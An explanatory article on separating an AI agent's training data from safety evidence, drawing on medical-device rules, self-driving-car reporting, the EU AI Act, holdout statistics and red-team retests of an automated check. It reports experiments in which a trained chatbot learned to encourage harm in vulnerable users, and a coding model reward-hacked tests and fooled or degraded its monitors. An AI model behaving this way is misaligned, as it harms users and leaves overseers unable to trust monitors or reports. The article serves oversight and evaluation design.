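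In another set-up, a chatbot advised simulated users about personal problems, and only some of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encourage the behavior, while it treated everyone else properly. The trained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

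Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and wrote the simulated users to reward it, so the results can't show how often this happens with real people. Average approval is still poor protection against such harm, because the affected users gave high ratings and the harm would have raised the average. Even an independent expert who reviewed 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable 2% of users.

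### Choosing with a test or training on it

A shop could avoid these problems by never training on approval and using it only to choose between finished agents. An example from AI alignment shows why choosing the agent with the most approvals can give a very different result from training on approval, even though both methods favor agents that reviewers approve.

Suppose developers have a long list of ideas for training an aligned system, meaning one that pursues the goals they intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail. If they build 1,000 systems from ideas picked at random, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned systems, 90 also pass. Half of the systems that pass are therefore aligned. Discarding the systems that fail raises the chance of getting an aligned system from 10% to 50%.

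Now suppose they train every system to pass the test. If a misaligned system needs only a small adjustment to pass, training will probably make that adjustment and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Nearly all 1,000 systems then pass, but only 10% of them are aligned.

| Use of the test | Aligned systems that pass | Misaligned systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
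| Selection only | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| Training target | about 100 of 100 | about 900 of 900 | about 10% |

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The 10% depends on the assumption that faking the test is easier than becoming aligned. For the refund shop, the equivalent question is whether it is easier for the agent to learn the refund policy or to learn to write proposals that look as if it knows the policy.

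Selection has limits too. Only 18% of the systems in the example pass, so the developers should expect to build five or six for each one they keep, and large training runs are expensive. Systems built by one team also tend to share the same flaws, so several failures should make the team doubt its whole list of ideas. If only 1% of the ideas work and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance that a system is aligned from 1% to about 2%. And engineers who use each failure to design the next system are no longer sampling at random, although this has usually done less damage than training directly on a test.

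#### When a proxy is more useful in training

Some researchers reply that a good proxy can do more for a system during training than it would as a test afterwards. Bayes' rule in terms of odds makes the trade-off clear:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned systems / pass rate of misaligned systems)

In the example, selection gives odds of 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance of alignment. Training on the test reduces the second factor, possibly to 1, but may raise the first. If this training produces aligned systems 60% of the time, the developers do better than with selection, even though the test no longer provides evidence of alignment; at 30%, they do worse. Training on a proxy may be especially useful early on, when a system is too weak to fake the desired behavior and its habits are still forming.

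This reply is correct, and it fits the evidence that fine-tuning on people's explained decisions can carry over to new situations. A shop that refused to train on any of its corrections might have a worse agent. But producing a good system and knowing that it is good are separate tasks. If a training method produces a good system 60% of the time, developers can't use a test that every system now passes to tell whether theirs is good. They need other evidence to justify removing human review.

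#### Does alignment need a holdout?

Others doubt that holdouts, which are borrowed from ordinary machine learning, suit alignment. Parents don't usually leave part of a child's moral education untaught to test whether the rest has generalized. On this view, developers should train on many strong and varied signals of good behavior, because it would be hard for a system to satisfy all of them without behaving well. Developers might accept tests that are less independent in exchange for better training.

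The comparison with parents is a fair argument for teaching more, but parents can watch their children for years in situations no one prepared the children for. Critics of the proposal answer that developers need to keep some signals out of training to find out whether training on varied signals produced good behavior or only better concealment. Even those who favor more training on proxies agree that keeping some signals out is desirable. The two sides disagree about how much of the signals' independence from training to give up, which depends partly on whether a signal stays reliable just because nobody trained on it.

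### Monitors that deteriorate without being trained against

Experiments in 2026 suggest that it doesn't always. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could cheat by writing code that returned the expected answers to a visible test. The model earned a reward for passing the test. In most runs, it lost some of that reward if one chosen monitor rated the solution suspicious. The other monitors scored the solutions but didn't influence training.

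Some monitors were language models, either weaker or stronger, that read the code alone or with the model's written reasoning. The others were probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception or cheating in a model's internal activity. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new solutions, so any drop in their accuracy came from a change in what the trained model wrote.

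The researchers distinguished two kinds of monitor failure. A monitor is evaded if its suspicion scores for cheating fall, so that its old alarm threshold misses more of it. Resetting the threshold helps if cheating still scores higher than honest work. A monitor is degraded if it becomes worse at telling cheating from honest work, and no threshold can fully repair that.

Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors on average, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the weaker language model also seemed to degrade the probes. The trained model rarely evaded the stronger language model, however, and training against that monitor seemed to make most of the others better at spotting cheating. Not all of the decline came from training against a monitor. Most monitors became slightly less accurate even in control runs that penalised nothing, probably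 because the solutions changed as cheating spread.

In one run against the weaker monitor, the model began declaring hundreds of times that its code was perfect, and the weaker monitor accepted this. The stronger monitor, which played no part in training, began to rate everything as more suspicious, including honest solutions written in the same style. At the start, it rated a random cheat as more suspicious than a random honest solution 99.6% of the time, but by the end it did so 81% of the time. The other monitors could no longer distinguish cheating from honest work at all.

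These results come from a few dozen runs of one small model on one kind of task, and many estimates have wide margins of error. They show that an untouched monitor can deteriorate, but give little idea of how often that would happen in a deployed system. The researchers also could not have predicted which monitors would deteriorate.

A shop that uses a second model as an independent auditor therefore can't assume that keeping the auditor's verdicts out of training means the auditor still works. As with the clerk, the shop has to measure the auditor's catch rate again after training. In the experiments, monitors tended to deteriorate gradually, so checking them several times during training would give earlier warning than a single check at the end. But if engineers adjust training whenever the auditor's results look bad, they begin to optimise for the auditor's approval as well.

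## Rules on training and test data in medical devices, self-driving cars and EU law

The refund shop can test its agent however it likes, but makers of medical devices and self-driving cars have less freedom because regulators control what they may sell or put on the road. The EU will soon impose related duties on AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. The table compares how the three regimes treat records from real use.

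| | May a company train on records from use? | Must it keep test data separate? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the US | Yes, under a plan agreed in advance | The regulator recommends it in detail | The regulator reviews the plan, and the maker tests each update |
| Self-driving cars in California | Yes | The reporting rules don't ask | The state, mostly from companies' own reports |
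| High-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 | Yes, if it deals with feedback loops | Tests must be independent, but the law doesn't define how | Usually the provider itself |

### Medical devices

Most medical AI has been "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same result until the maker releases a new version. In the US, a significant change usually requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To avoid applying for every retraining, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps those parts.

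Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without applying again. The recommendations aren't binding, but an authorised plan is, and a maker that departs from it may be selling an illegal device.

Retraining on data from real use is allowed, and the FDA counts it among the main benefits of medical AI. A plan can specify what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a change in the patients. For test data, the 2024 edition recommends "sequestration", which means that the device's developers cannot access the test set for development. The test data should also generally come from several hospitals or clinics that supplied none of the training data. This is a grouped split by site, and it prevents a model from scoring well because it has learned one hospital's scanners and practices.

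The FDA doesn't forbid makers to reuse a test set, but it asks those who plan to how they will avoid learning too much about the cases from the results. It leaves the method to them. It also recommends comparing each update with both the previous version and the original device. Without the comparison with the original, ten updates that each lost half a point could all pass as about as good as the previous version, and the device would end up 5 points worse.

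If an update misses the criteria set in advance, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. However, if the maker traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it may run the test again.

#### When the software and the doctors make the same mistakes

Many tests of medical software use doctors' opinions as the right answers. The FDA asks makers how many doctors gave an opinion, what they saw and how disagreements were settled. It also asks whether the doctors' errors are independent of the software's or tend to occur on the same cases.

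Software's rate of agreement with doctors can differ greatly from its accuracy. Suppose software is right on 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses and the doctors are right on 95%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 86% of cases (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05), so agreement understates the software's accuracy. If the software is wrong on every case the doctors get wrong, they agree on 95%, so agreement overstates it.

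The FDA's question applies directly to the refund clerk, whose verdicts the shop uses as both training data and test answers.

#### Reusing a medical test set

Good medical test sets are expensive, so makers are tempted to use one repeatedly. Alexej Gossmann and colleagues at the FDA studied this in 2018 for algorithms that keep changing. In their simulations, reuse led to overfitting even when developers saw only one overall score each time. Thresholdout, which protects a holdout set by adding noise to the answers, greatly reduced the overfitting but made the reported scores slightly less certain. The researchers also extended some of Thresholdout's guarantees to the AUC, a common measure in medical imaging.

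Gossmann later co-wrote *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), for the small test sets typical of medicine. It treats each proposed update as a statistical test and limits the chance of approving even one unacceptable update. The Bonferroni-style method would divide the permitted error equally, so with a 5% limit and five updates, each must pass at the 1% level.

That is stricter than necessary if most updates are good. The paper builds on procedures that reuse the allowance from successful tests. In the simplest version, five updates are fixed in advance and each starts with 1%. If the first passes, its 1% is added to the second's, so the second only has to pass at 2%. After four successes in a row, the fifth only has to pass at 5%. After a failure, the next update is tested at its own 1%.

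When later updates depend on earlier results, the procedure has to cover a tree of possible updates, with one branch for each pass and each failure. In the paper's experiments, recycling led to the approval of many more beneficial updates than equal division while still controlling the error rate. The researchers expect developers not to overfit on purpose, which is more plausible for a company answerable to the FDA than for an anonymous entrant in an online competition.

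### Learning, potential and retention

A fixed test set gradually goes out of date, but if both the model and the test set have changed, a better score could mean a better model or easier cases. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose three measures to separate these two explanations. They work at the FDA, but the paper isn't FDA policy.

Let S(M|D) be the score of model M on test set D, let V be the current version and V−1 the one before. The first two measures are:

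- learning = S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)
- potential = S(M_{V−1} | D_{V−1}) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)

Learning compares the new and old models on the same new cases, so it shows what the update contributed. Potential compares the old model's scores on the old and new cases. It is positive when the new cases are harder for the old model, which leaves more for an update to gain. Subtracting one from the other gives the change that an ordinary report would show:

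change in score = learning − potential

In Burgon and colleagues' first example, two devices both improve from 0.6 to 0.8.

| | Old model, old cases | Old model, new cases | New model, new cases | Learning | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cases got easier | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| The model got better | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The third measure, retention, is the new model's average score on all the earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones:

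retention = Σ S(M_V | D_v) × W(V−1−v), for v from 0 to V−1

The weight W of each earlier test set shrinks exponentially with the set's age, and the weights add up to 1. At the rate Burgon and colleagues use, if there are two earlier test sets, the newer one gets about 62% of the weight and the older one 38%. A model that scored 0.9 on the newer set and 0.7 on the older would have a retention of 0.82. Low retention matters if patients like those in the old sets still come to the clinic.

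They tested the measures on an X-ray image classifier, updating the model four times as the patient population changed. They used data from 1,050 patients to train each version and data from 300 to test it, and they repeated every experiment 25 times.

- When one group of patients gradually replaced another, the score and retention stayed fairly stable. Learning closely followed potential, so the model was adapting about as much as the new cases required.
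- When the researchers froze all but the last layer of the model, the score slowly fell. Retention held up, but learning never reached potential. The model had not forgotten the old patients, but it couldn't adapt to the new ones.
- When the patients changed twice, the score peaked at the second update. Potential was at its lowest there, so the peak owed more to easier cases than to a better model.

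At the third update in that last experiment, the score fell while retention rose. A manager who looked only at the score might have rejected an update that improved the model on earlier patients. The changes were simulated in one imaging task, so the results show what the measures can reveal but not how often real devices fail in these ways.

The refund shop could use the same subtraction. Suppose agreement rises from 92% in December to 96% in January, after fine-tuning. If the old agent would have reached 95% on January's refunds, fine-tuning contributed 1 point and the easier month contributed 3. To measure this, the clerk would have to judge both agents' proposals for the same refunds without knowing which agent wrote them. Even then, the gain from learning would include any agreement that came from the new agent copying the clerk's mistakes.

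### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have long used a measure similar to an agreement rate. In testing, a safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when necessary. California called each takeover a disengagement and required companies with test permits to report them every year. If a car goes 10,000 miles between disengagements, the safety driver has in effect approved 10,000 miles of its driving.

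A takeover also produces training data. The car records what it was about to do and what the driver did instead, so engineers can label the scene and train the next version on it. That version should then need fewer takeovers there.

#### Why disengagement rates compare poorly

Suppose company A's software would cause 5 dangerous situations in 100,000 miles. Its cautious drivers prevent all 5 and take over another 15 times when they didn't need to, so A records one disengagement every 5,000 miles. Company B's software would cause 10 dangerous situations over the same distance. Its drivers prevent 8, miss 2 and take over unnecessarily twice, so B records one disengagement every 10,000 miles. B has the better rate, although its software is twice as dangerous and its drivers are less careful.

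Companies also had to interpret what counted as a disengagement. The term covered technical failures and takeovers required for safe operation, so someone had to decide afterwards whether safety had required a takeover. The number of disengagements also depends on the route, since a driver has few reasons to intervene on an empty suburban road.

According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the reports excluded simulations, driving on private roads, testing in other states and all driving under deployment permits, which allow commercial service. The most advanced operations therefore dropped out of the data once they were deployed. The department also warns that the reports aren't designed for comparing companies.

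#### Tesla's priority routes

In July 2024, Grace Kay of Business Insider reported that Tesla had given special attention to data from its chief executive, Elon Musk, and from well-known customers. According to Electrek (2024), which summarised the report, her sources were more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one of them anonymous. They said workers examined images and video from Musk's cars with great care and gave "VIP" treatment to data from drivers such as YouTubers. The software may therefore have driven better on those people's usual routes.

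In accounts Reuters published in May 2026, four former employees said that staff mapped routes and trained the software on specific hazards before public demonstrations, which made it look more capable than it was (Carrier Management, 2026). Electrek reported that before Tesla presented its Cybercab in October 2024, staff drove prototypes every night along the exact routes planned for the event. Tesla doubled the number of data labellers at its Utah office to about 300 in the six months before it launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025.

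Musk said publicly that Tesla used general AI solutions and didn't need high-precision maps of each area. The Star-Telegram's *Former Tesla AI data trainers deliver crucial message on robotaxis* contrasts this with the local mapping that the workers described. It also reports that two of them saw some driving behaviors improve and others get worse with each update.

If the accounts are right, results from those routes are affected by test-set leakage by location. The effect could be large. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 500 miles on routes its developers have worked on and every 50 miles elsewhere. A YouTuber who drives 90% of their miles on the first kind of route would average about 260 miles between takeovers, while an ordinary owner who drives 1% of their miles there would average about 50. These numbers are invented, and the reports contain no such rates.

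Training on particular streets can be reasonable. A robotaxi that only operates in one part of Austin needs to know those streets, and Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in California, also maps each area before it starts service there. But good results on those streets are poor evidence of how a company's cars will drive in another city or on customers' own roads. The accounts come mostly from anonymous former staff, and some of the extra attention may just have been good service for customers whose complaints reach millions of people.

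#### California's new reports

California ended disengagement reports with new rules that took effect on April 28, 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must now report:

- crashes, whatever type of permit the company holds
- the total number of miles driven
- system failures that stop the car from driving reliably, including those in which a test driver had to take over
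- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
- hard braking during tests, meaning a loss of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher

Most of these events don't depend on a driver's judgment. The reports of immobilisations also fill a gap, since the DMV previously learned about stranded cars from social media and the news. A company could still train its cars to score well on the new measures, for example by braking more gently even where braking hard would be safer, although the crash reports might reveal that. Companies don't have to disclose in any of the reports which routes or incidents they trained on.

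The rules also require 50,000 test miles with a driver before a company can get a driverless permit for an ordinary car, and 500,000 for a heavy truck. Mileage measures how much testing took place, but not how well it went or how many software versions were tested over those miles. Inside Global Tech notes that companies must also argue, in a more rigorous safety case, that the vehicle is safe.

It has become easier for the DMV to limit a company's self-driving cars. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, but now it can also reduce a fleet, restrict where and when it drives, or require a person in the car. The DMV still depends heavily on companies' own records, however. In 2023 it revoked the driverless permit of Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after claims that Cruise had shown officials a video of a crash but paused it before the part where the car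 dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, deciding on public benefits and assessing someone's risk of becoming a crime victim. An ordinary refund agent isn't listed as high-risk. Suppose instead that a company sells software that ranks job applicants, fine-tunes it on the changes recruiters make to the rankings, and then reports that recruiters are changing fewer of them.

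Several articles bear on this:

- **Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26).** The system must record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. The provider, which is the company that supplies the system, and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider has to help them stay alert to automation bias.
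- **Feedback loops (Article 15).** If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and deal with any such loops that remain.
- **Monitoring after release (Article 72).** The provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, to check that it still meets the law's requirements.

The company may therefore train on the recruiters' changes and also use the logs in its monitoring. No article expressly prevents it from using the same records for both, or requires it to discount the drop in the rate of changes after training.

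The feedback rule comes closest, because fine-tuning on the choices of recruiters who saw the software's ranking first can feed the software's bias back into it. But the rule is about reducing bias, and a company could satisfy it without measuring how many bad rankings its recruiters miss. It is also unclear whether software that the company fine-tunes twice a year "continues to learn" under the Act or is replaced by a new version each time.

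Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits a system's risk and autonomy, which doesn't always mean checking every decision. It sets no target for how often people should override the system. This is sensible, because a target would encourage people to override decisions unnecessarily. A low override rate doesn't entitle a company to end human oversight.

The Act defines testing as an independent evaluation before release and requires providers to fix measures of success in advance. It doesn't specify how independent the test data must be or how often a provider may reuse them, so the answers will depend largely on technical standards and on how regulators read the text. A major change generally requires a new assessment unless the provider described that change in the original assessment, much as under an FDA plan.

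For most systems on the high-risk list, the provider carries out that assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for many products that already need independent approval, such as medical devices. National authorities can ask for the documentation later. The six-month minimum for keeping logs could be too short, because an investigator may need older records to work out what data a version of the system was trained on.

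None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, and they now start on December 2, 2027 for systems on the list and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duties on risk management, data and human oversight did not change. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the revision was mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

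### From one fixed task to a general-purpose agent

All three regimes rely on companies to collect most of the evidence, but someone outside the company can demand it or restrict the product. None accepts a fall in human corrections as sufficient proof of safety. California has stopped collecting its version of the correction count for self-driving cars, and the FDA expects companies to test devices against the best available answer.

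These methods are hardest to apply to a general-purpose agent. An X-ray classifier has one intended use, so its maker can say which patients it is for and test it on a sample of them. An agent that answers a shop's customers, issues refunds and edits the shop's database has no single population of cases to sample.

An agent's actions also change the case. Burgon and colleagues could run an old model on new X-rays because the images stay the same whatever the model outputs. But when an agent asks a customer a question, it gets an answer that a different version might never have received, so the shop can't always replay the case to compare the two versions. An agent with a memory can also change after every correction, whereas a medical device changes in distinct steps.

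The FDA is only starting to deal with generative AI, which includes the language models behind most agents. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, and its announcement acknowledged that they may bring risks that earlier medical AI did not (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposal as a "competency-based approach". The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. Finalising it is a priority for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

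Under the AI Act, a system's purpose matters more than its technology. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, even if another company built the agent.

An organisation can make an agent more like a medical device by granting it autonomy for one defined task, such as refunds under $50 for damaged goods, and testing it on those refunds. The comparison is limited because an agent with access to payments and customer data can do things that no test of its refund decisions would cover, whereas a faulty X-ray classifier can only give a wrong result. The organisation therefore also has to restrict which tools the agent can use and how much it can spend.

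## How to keep training data and safety evidence apart

The refund shop wants to keep training its agent on the clerk's corrections and also to find out whether the agent can safely work alone. It can do both if it sets some cases aside as evidence before anyone knows how they will turn out. The eight steps below combine statistical results with practices from medicine, airport screening and AI security testing. The combination is untested and is not an established standard. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar design for agents that change their own instructions, memory or tools, but tests it only in a simulation.

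| Step | Fault it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assign whole groups of related cases at random to training or evidence, before anyone sees the outcome | Leakage between linked cases, and hand-picked evidence | Fewer cases to train on |
| 2. Keep agreements as well as disagreements in the evidence pool | Errors that the reviewer approved stay hidden | Many second reviews that find nothing wrong |
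| 3. Judge evidence cases by blind review, and by real outcomes where these exist | The agent's answer influences the verdict on it | A second reviewer's time |
| 4. Add seeded cases for rare, serious errors | Ordinary work contains too few of them | Writing realistic cases and replacing them |
| 5. Fix the version and tie the evidence to it | One version gets credit for another's results | The agent can't improve during the test |
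| 6. Log every look at the evidence, and tell developers only the gate's decision | Holdout reuse | Developers learn nothing from the failures |
| 7. Once evidence has guided a change, retire it to training and collect more | Developers have already studied the test | Months of waiting for new cases |
| 8. Keep auditing a random sample after granting autonomy | Later errors leave no record | Some human review never ends |

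### Which cases become evidence

The shop's software gives each new customer a permanent random label, "training" for 90% of them and "evidence" for 10%. Every later complaint or appeal from that customer keeps the label. If an evidence customer's lamp turns out to be from the same faulty batch as a training customer's, the evidence case moves to training, regardless of its verdict. The remaining evidence covers only customers the agent has never trained on.

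The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US research collaboration, divides patients in much the same way. Developers can train on an open pool, and MIDRC tests their algorithms on a sequestered pool they never see. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023) describes how MIDRC's software handles each new batch. If a patient is already in one of the pools, their new images go to the same pool. The software groups the remaining patients by clinical site, type of image, COVID-19 status and demographic characteristics, then randomly assigns about 80% of each group to the open pool and 20% to the sequestered one.

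In 2,000 simulated splits of 5,000 patients, sorting the patients before the random draw matched the pools better than a plain random draw did, except for very small groups, such as one of 17. The shop could likewise sort new customers by the type and value of their first complaint, so that a month's few large refunds don't all end up in one pool.

Assigning cases before reading the verdicts matters as much as assigning them at random. An engineer who has already read the verdicts will be tempted to send the most instructive failures to training, and doing so would leave the easy cases as safety evidence.

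Developers may object to withholding corrections from training because corrections are scarce and losing any of them makes the agent worse. At 1,000 decisions a month with an 8% correction rate, a 10% evidence share withholds about 8 of the 80 monthly corrections. That loss matters if one of the 8 is the year's only example of an unusual fraud. For common complaints it is small and mostly a delay, since the shop can train on the cases after the gate decision. The other 72 may also improve the agent more if the clerk explains them, as explained answers did in DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o. Customers are not affected, because the clerk still corrects their refunds. The software only has to keep the withheld corrections out of the agent's training data and memory.

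Approvals belong in the evidence pool because some of them are wrong. A random tenth of the 1,000 decisions in the earlier invented example would contain, on average, 8 disagreements and 92 approvals, 4 of them wrong. A second reviewer who looked only at the disagreements would find 6 of the agent's 10 errors. To find the other 4, someone has to re-examine all 92 approvals. At five minutes a case, reviewing the whole sample takes a little over eight hours a month.

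### Blind review and real outcomes

The second reviewer works blind, using the file as it stood when the agent decided. The reviewer records a decision and a reason, and software compares the decision with the agent's. The shop has to settle beforehand how large a difference counts as an error, because $30 and $35 may both be reasonable for a broken lamp.

Real outcomes, where they exist, are better evidence than opinions. A returned lamp may turn out to be undamaged, or a bank may reverse a payment as fraudulent. But outcomes arrive late and only for some refunds, so the shop should set a waiting period in advance and count the cases that still have no outcome when it ends.

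The calculation also has to allow for errors that blind reviewers miss. If a reviewer catches 60% of serious errors and finds none in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, compared with 1% for a perfect reviewer. A second blind reviewer who also caught 60%, independently of the first, would raise the combined catch rate to 84% and lower the limit to about 1.2%. Reviewers trained in the same workplace probably miss many of the same errors, though, so the real gain would be smaller.

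AI reviewers have this problem too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that models from the same family tend to fail together and prefer their own outputs, and that a panel of similar AI judges provides far fewer independent votes than it has members. A model from the agent's own family is therefore a poor choice of blind reviewer.

A third person usually has to settle cases where the agent and the blind reviewer disagree. If that person reviews only these cases, any error that the agent and the reviewer both made will go undetected, so a random sample of the cases where they agree needs to be checked just as carefully.

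Lonkar's simulation shows how an overgenerous evaluator can let harmful updates through. In one condition, harmful updates made an agent 10 points worse, but the evaluator scored every update 25 points too high, so the harmful ones appeared to make the agent 15 points better. A gate that relied on these scores accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while one that first measured the evaluator's bias against a trusted reference accepted none. With 5,000 test cases and another 5,000 for measuring the bias, for each update and each measure, the second gate approved only 66% of the useful updates. It approved all of them with 20,000 of each. The simulation used invented effects and a cautious statistical bound, so a real organisation might need less data, but few could collect samples of that size for every update.

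### Seeded cases in airport screening

Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks of reviewers but don't say how many an organisation needs. Airports have more experience with such checks. Their software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into scans of real passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted image. In the EU, screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold must take extra training.

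In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of these records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. While the average detection rate was 90% or lower, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough to compare groups, but for decisions about an individual, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images.

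They also compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. The planted images therefore helped distinguish strong screeners from weak ones but overstated how many real threats either group would catch.

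The same bias would make the refund agent look safer than it is, because overstating the clerk's catch rate lowers the calculated limit on the agent's error rate.

Seeded cases lose value as people become familiar with them. Detection rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. They advise replacing more images, starting with the easiest, when average detection approaches 90%.

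Some seeds are recognisable from the start. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and their ratings imply that 34% of such images contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners found fault with 65% of the threats that the software had projected onto loose items in a tray, but with only 8% of those inside a bag. The shop can make its seeds more realistic by altering real past refunds rather than inventing customers. It can also ask the clerk after each test period which cases looked planted, and report the catch rate with and without them.

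If the shop plants errors in 3% of its 1,000 monthly proposals, it gets 30 seeded cases a month and needs more than three months to reach 100. A clerk who caught 60 of those 100 would have a true catch rate of roughly 50% to 69%. The shop should also include some correct proposals that it has checked thoroughly, to measure how often the clerk overturns a right answer. The airport's system didn't record usable data on false alarms.

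The shop can use seeded cases to test the agent as well, by sending it invented fraudulent claims through an account that can't pay out. These results need a separate line in any report. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that cases chosen for their difficulty can't be used to estimate average performance. If 10 of 50 invented frauds fool the agent, it has a weakness against those frauds, but it doesn't necessarily get 20% of ordinary refunds wrong.

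### One version, few looks

A version of the agent includes its instructions, memory and tools as well as the underlying model, so the shop has to freeze all of them during the test. While they are frozen, the agent will repeat mistakes the clerk has already corrected. The clerk will still catch some of them, and engineers can use the training pool to build the next version.

Evidence can go out of date before publication. Anthropic's August 2026 article on Claude Code's automated check compared the check with OpenAI's Auto-review. The article named the version of each product and noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results.

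Lonkar proposes logging the version, cases, evaluator and scoring rules used in each test, and whether any result reached the process that designs new versions. Neither the agent nor its developers should be able to edit the log. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes that the evidence often comes from the audited system's own logs, which the agent or its provider could alter. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says that an agent may request more authority but must not decide whether the evidence for it is sufficient.

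The developers then hear only "pass", "fail" or "not enough evidence". REUSE and Thresholdout showed that every further detail helps the next version fit the test. "Not enough evidence" is separate from "fail" because an agent with 150 clean cases is in a different position from one that has made a serious error, though neither should work alone yet.

Developers who are told that their system failed can look for the cause in the training pool, which should contain similar failures if the random assignment worked. Similarly, MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, divides the prompts for its AILuminate safety test into a public practice set, which developers may use to improve their systems, and a hidden official set. According to MLCommons, an online practice test also uses about half of the full prompt set, so a developer who ran it many times could still adapt to some of the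 official questions.

A shop that rents its model has another problem, because running the test sends the evidence cases to the model's owner. *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a double-blind evaluation intended to solve this problem, in which the developer does not see the questions before the test. A small shop is more likely to rely on a contract that forbids the provider from keeping its data or training on it.

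#### When the evidence reveals a hazard

Suppose a blind reviewer finds in the second month that the agent has approved a fraudulent $5,000 credit. The shop should block such payments at once, even if that disrupts the test, tell the developers what happened, and move the case and everything linked to it into training. The failure stays on the record of the version that caused it, since otherwise the shop could erase bad results by moving them into training. The repaired agent is a new version, so the shop starts collecting evidence on it from zero.

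That can take the shop another three months. It may be quicker to leave the agent unchanged and have the payment software refuse any refund above $50. The evidence on smaller refunds still applies to the agent, but anyone deciding on its autonomy should know that the shop chose the limit after seeing a failure.

### The Apollo retest

Anthropic followed several of these steps when it worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week test of Claude Code's automated check:

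1. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and ran the check on them.
2. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, with recommendations.
3. Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects.
4. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had.

On that held-out set, the check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

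The second figure is small and easy to overlook. If the old version of the check misses 120 of 1,000 attacks, and the new version catches half of those but misses 2% of the other 880, the update removes 60 misses and adds about 18, so the total falls to about 78. A report that gave only the net improvement would leave out the 18 or so attacks that the old version caught and the new one misses.

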